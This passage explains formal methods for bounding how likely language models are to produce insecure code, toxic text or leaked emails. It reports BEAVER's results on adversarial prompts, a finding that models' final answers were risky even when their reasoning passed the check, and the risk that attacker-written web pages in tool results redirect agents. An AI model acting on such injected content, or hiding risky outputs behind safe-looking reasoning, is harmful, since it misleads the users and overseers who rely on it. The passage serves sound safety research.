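Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of passing the check is below 90 percent, and safe otherwise. The example prompt is risky because its probability of passing is at most 76 percent. They prove that no other order of exploration reaches the same level of detail with fewer runs of the model.

They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights. For each task, they combined requests with instructions meant to make the model misbehave, which gave 300 prompts. Replies could have at most 32 tokens in the tests for insecure code and toxic language:

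| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 103 | 54 | 54 | 142 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 117 | 59 | 281 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 120 | 19 | 262 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 97 | 57 | 93 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 155 | 25 | 279 | 1 |

The other prompts remained undecided, including 120 to 161 of the 300 in the code task. Each prompt took about two minutes to check. A third task tested whether models would reveal email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the possible adversarial prompts in this task were risky for every model. This figure is partly statistical because the 300 prompts were a random sample.

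On the toxicity task, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that drew replies at random. But both methods' results had to be certain, so the random method could count only the probabilities of the replies it had drawn. Ordinary sampling, which accepts a small chance of error, would do much better. The limit of 2,500 runs of the model allows 78 replies of 32 tokens, which is enough to estimate the share of toxic replies to within about 15 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Gemma's replies were toxic with a probability of at least 68 percent on average, so 78 replies would usually be enough to show that a prompt is risky.

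Guaranteed bounds would be most valuable for proving that harmful replies are extremely rare, but BEAVER is far from able to do this. In the toxicity task, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 21 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. To show that harmful replies have a probability below one in a million, BEAVER would have to explore replies that make up more than 99.9999 percent of the total probability.

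Longer replies make this much harder. Suppose the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9. After 66 tokens, even the most likely text has a probability below 0.001, the level at which BEAVER stopped exploring in the code and toxicity tasks. After 500 tokens, its probability is about 10⁻²³. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible replies grows very quickly with length. Their results apply only when the program draws tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities, which BEAVER needs access to.

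The method used to check replies also limits what the results establish. For the email addresses, a program compared the reply with a fixed list. For toxicity, another trained network classified the reply, so the bounds apply only to what that network labels as toxic. They remain mathematically correct even if the network often misjudges replies.

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Judging such a model's safety by its reasoning alone, as people may do, can miss risky answers. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two of these models and selected cases in which the draft code in the reasoning passed the security check. The final answer was still risky in 22 percent of these cases for one model and 49 percent for the other.

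*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses a related method. It turns part of the tree of possible replies into a Markov chain, a list of states with a probability for each step between them, and assigns the probability of all unexplored branches to separate end states. A probabilistic model checker, an existing type of program, can then compute the probability of reaching a state with a given property. The result is never higher than the true probability, so the number of prompts for which it exceeds a threshold is never higher than the true number.

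### Models that act through tools

These methods check the text of a reply, but many language models can also run commands, send emails and change files. Suppose a model outputs a command to delete a folder called "reports". Deleting the folder is routine housekeeping if there is a backup, and a serious loss if there isn't. The command is the same either way, so no check of the text alone can distinguish the two cases. A specification therefore has to describe the state of the computer, what the command does to it, and which resulting states are acceptable.

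Such a specification can make a proof easier, because the proof can rely on parts of the system that are simpler than the model. If the operating system lets the model read the folder but not change it, the model can't delete the folder. This proof depends on the operating system's access rules and not on the model's weights, just as two of the three proofs for the robot and the wall didn't depend on the network's weights. But access rules exclude only actions that someone can define in advance, so a model with permission to send emails can still send a misleading one.

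Tools also change the model's input. After each action the model receives the result, which may include a web page written by an attacker, so a certificate for the user's original prompt does not cover the next step. The risk also adds up over the steps of a task. If the probability of a forbidden action is at most 1 percent at every step, this guarantees only that the probability of one occurring during a 50-step task is at most 50 percent.

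### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to the effects of AI systems on the world. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

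The best argument for this programme is that tests can't rule out rare failures, and a single failure of a very capable system could be disastrous. A verifier could check each plan before the system carries it out, or check a simpler controller that takes over when a plan looks dangerous, so the proof doesn't have to cover billions of weights. The world model can allow for a range of possible outcomes instead of predicting everything exactly. Writing the models and proofs would take a huge amount of work, but AI systems could do much of it, since a simple program can check a proof that was very hard to find.

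In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough to prove that an AI system is safe. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the model of the world is accurate. For example, to prove that a new molecule is harmless, we would need a model of the human body that predicts all the molecule's relevant effects, and measurements of the people who might be exposed to it. A more capable AI system might find proofs faster, but it couldn't deduce biological facts that nobody has measured.

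Allowing for a range of outcomes only partly answers this objection. If the range is too narrow, it may omit what actually happens. If it is wide enough to include everything that might happen, almost any useful action could lead to harm in some case, so the verifier would reject it.

The 2026 competition for closed-loop verification shows that this is already difficult for small systems. The VerticalCAS problem had simple equations of motion, but at one rate of descent the verdict still depended on which permitted acceleration a single pilot chose. The effects of a chatbot's advice on millions of people are much harder to model. For harms that depend on biology or human behaviour, the evidence so far favours Dickson.

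The programme is much more promising where the relevant part of the world is software, because people can describe a program exactly. If an AI system writes a program to sort numbers, it could also supply a proof that the program is correct. Anyone could check that proof without knowing anything about the system's weights.
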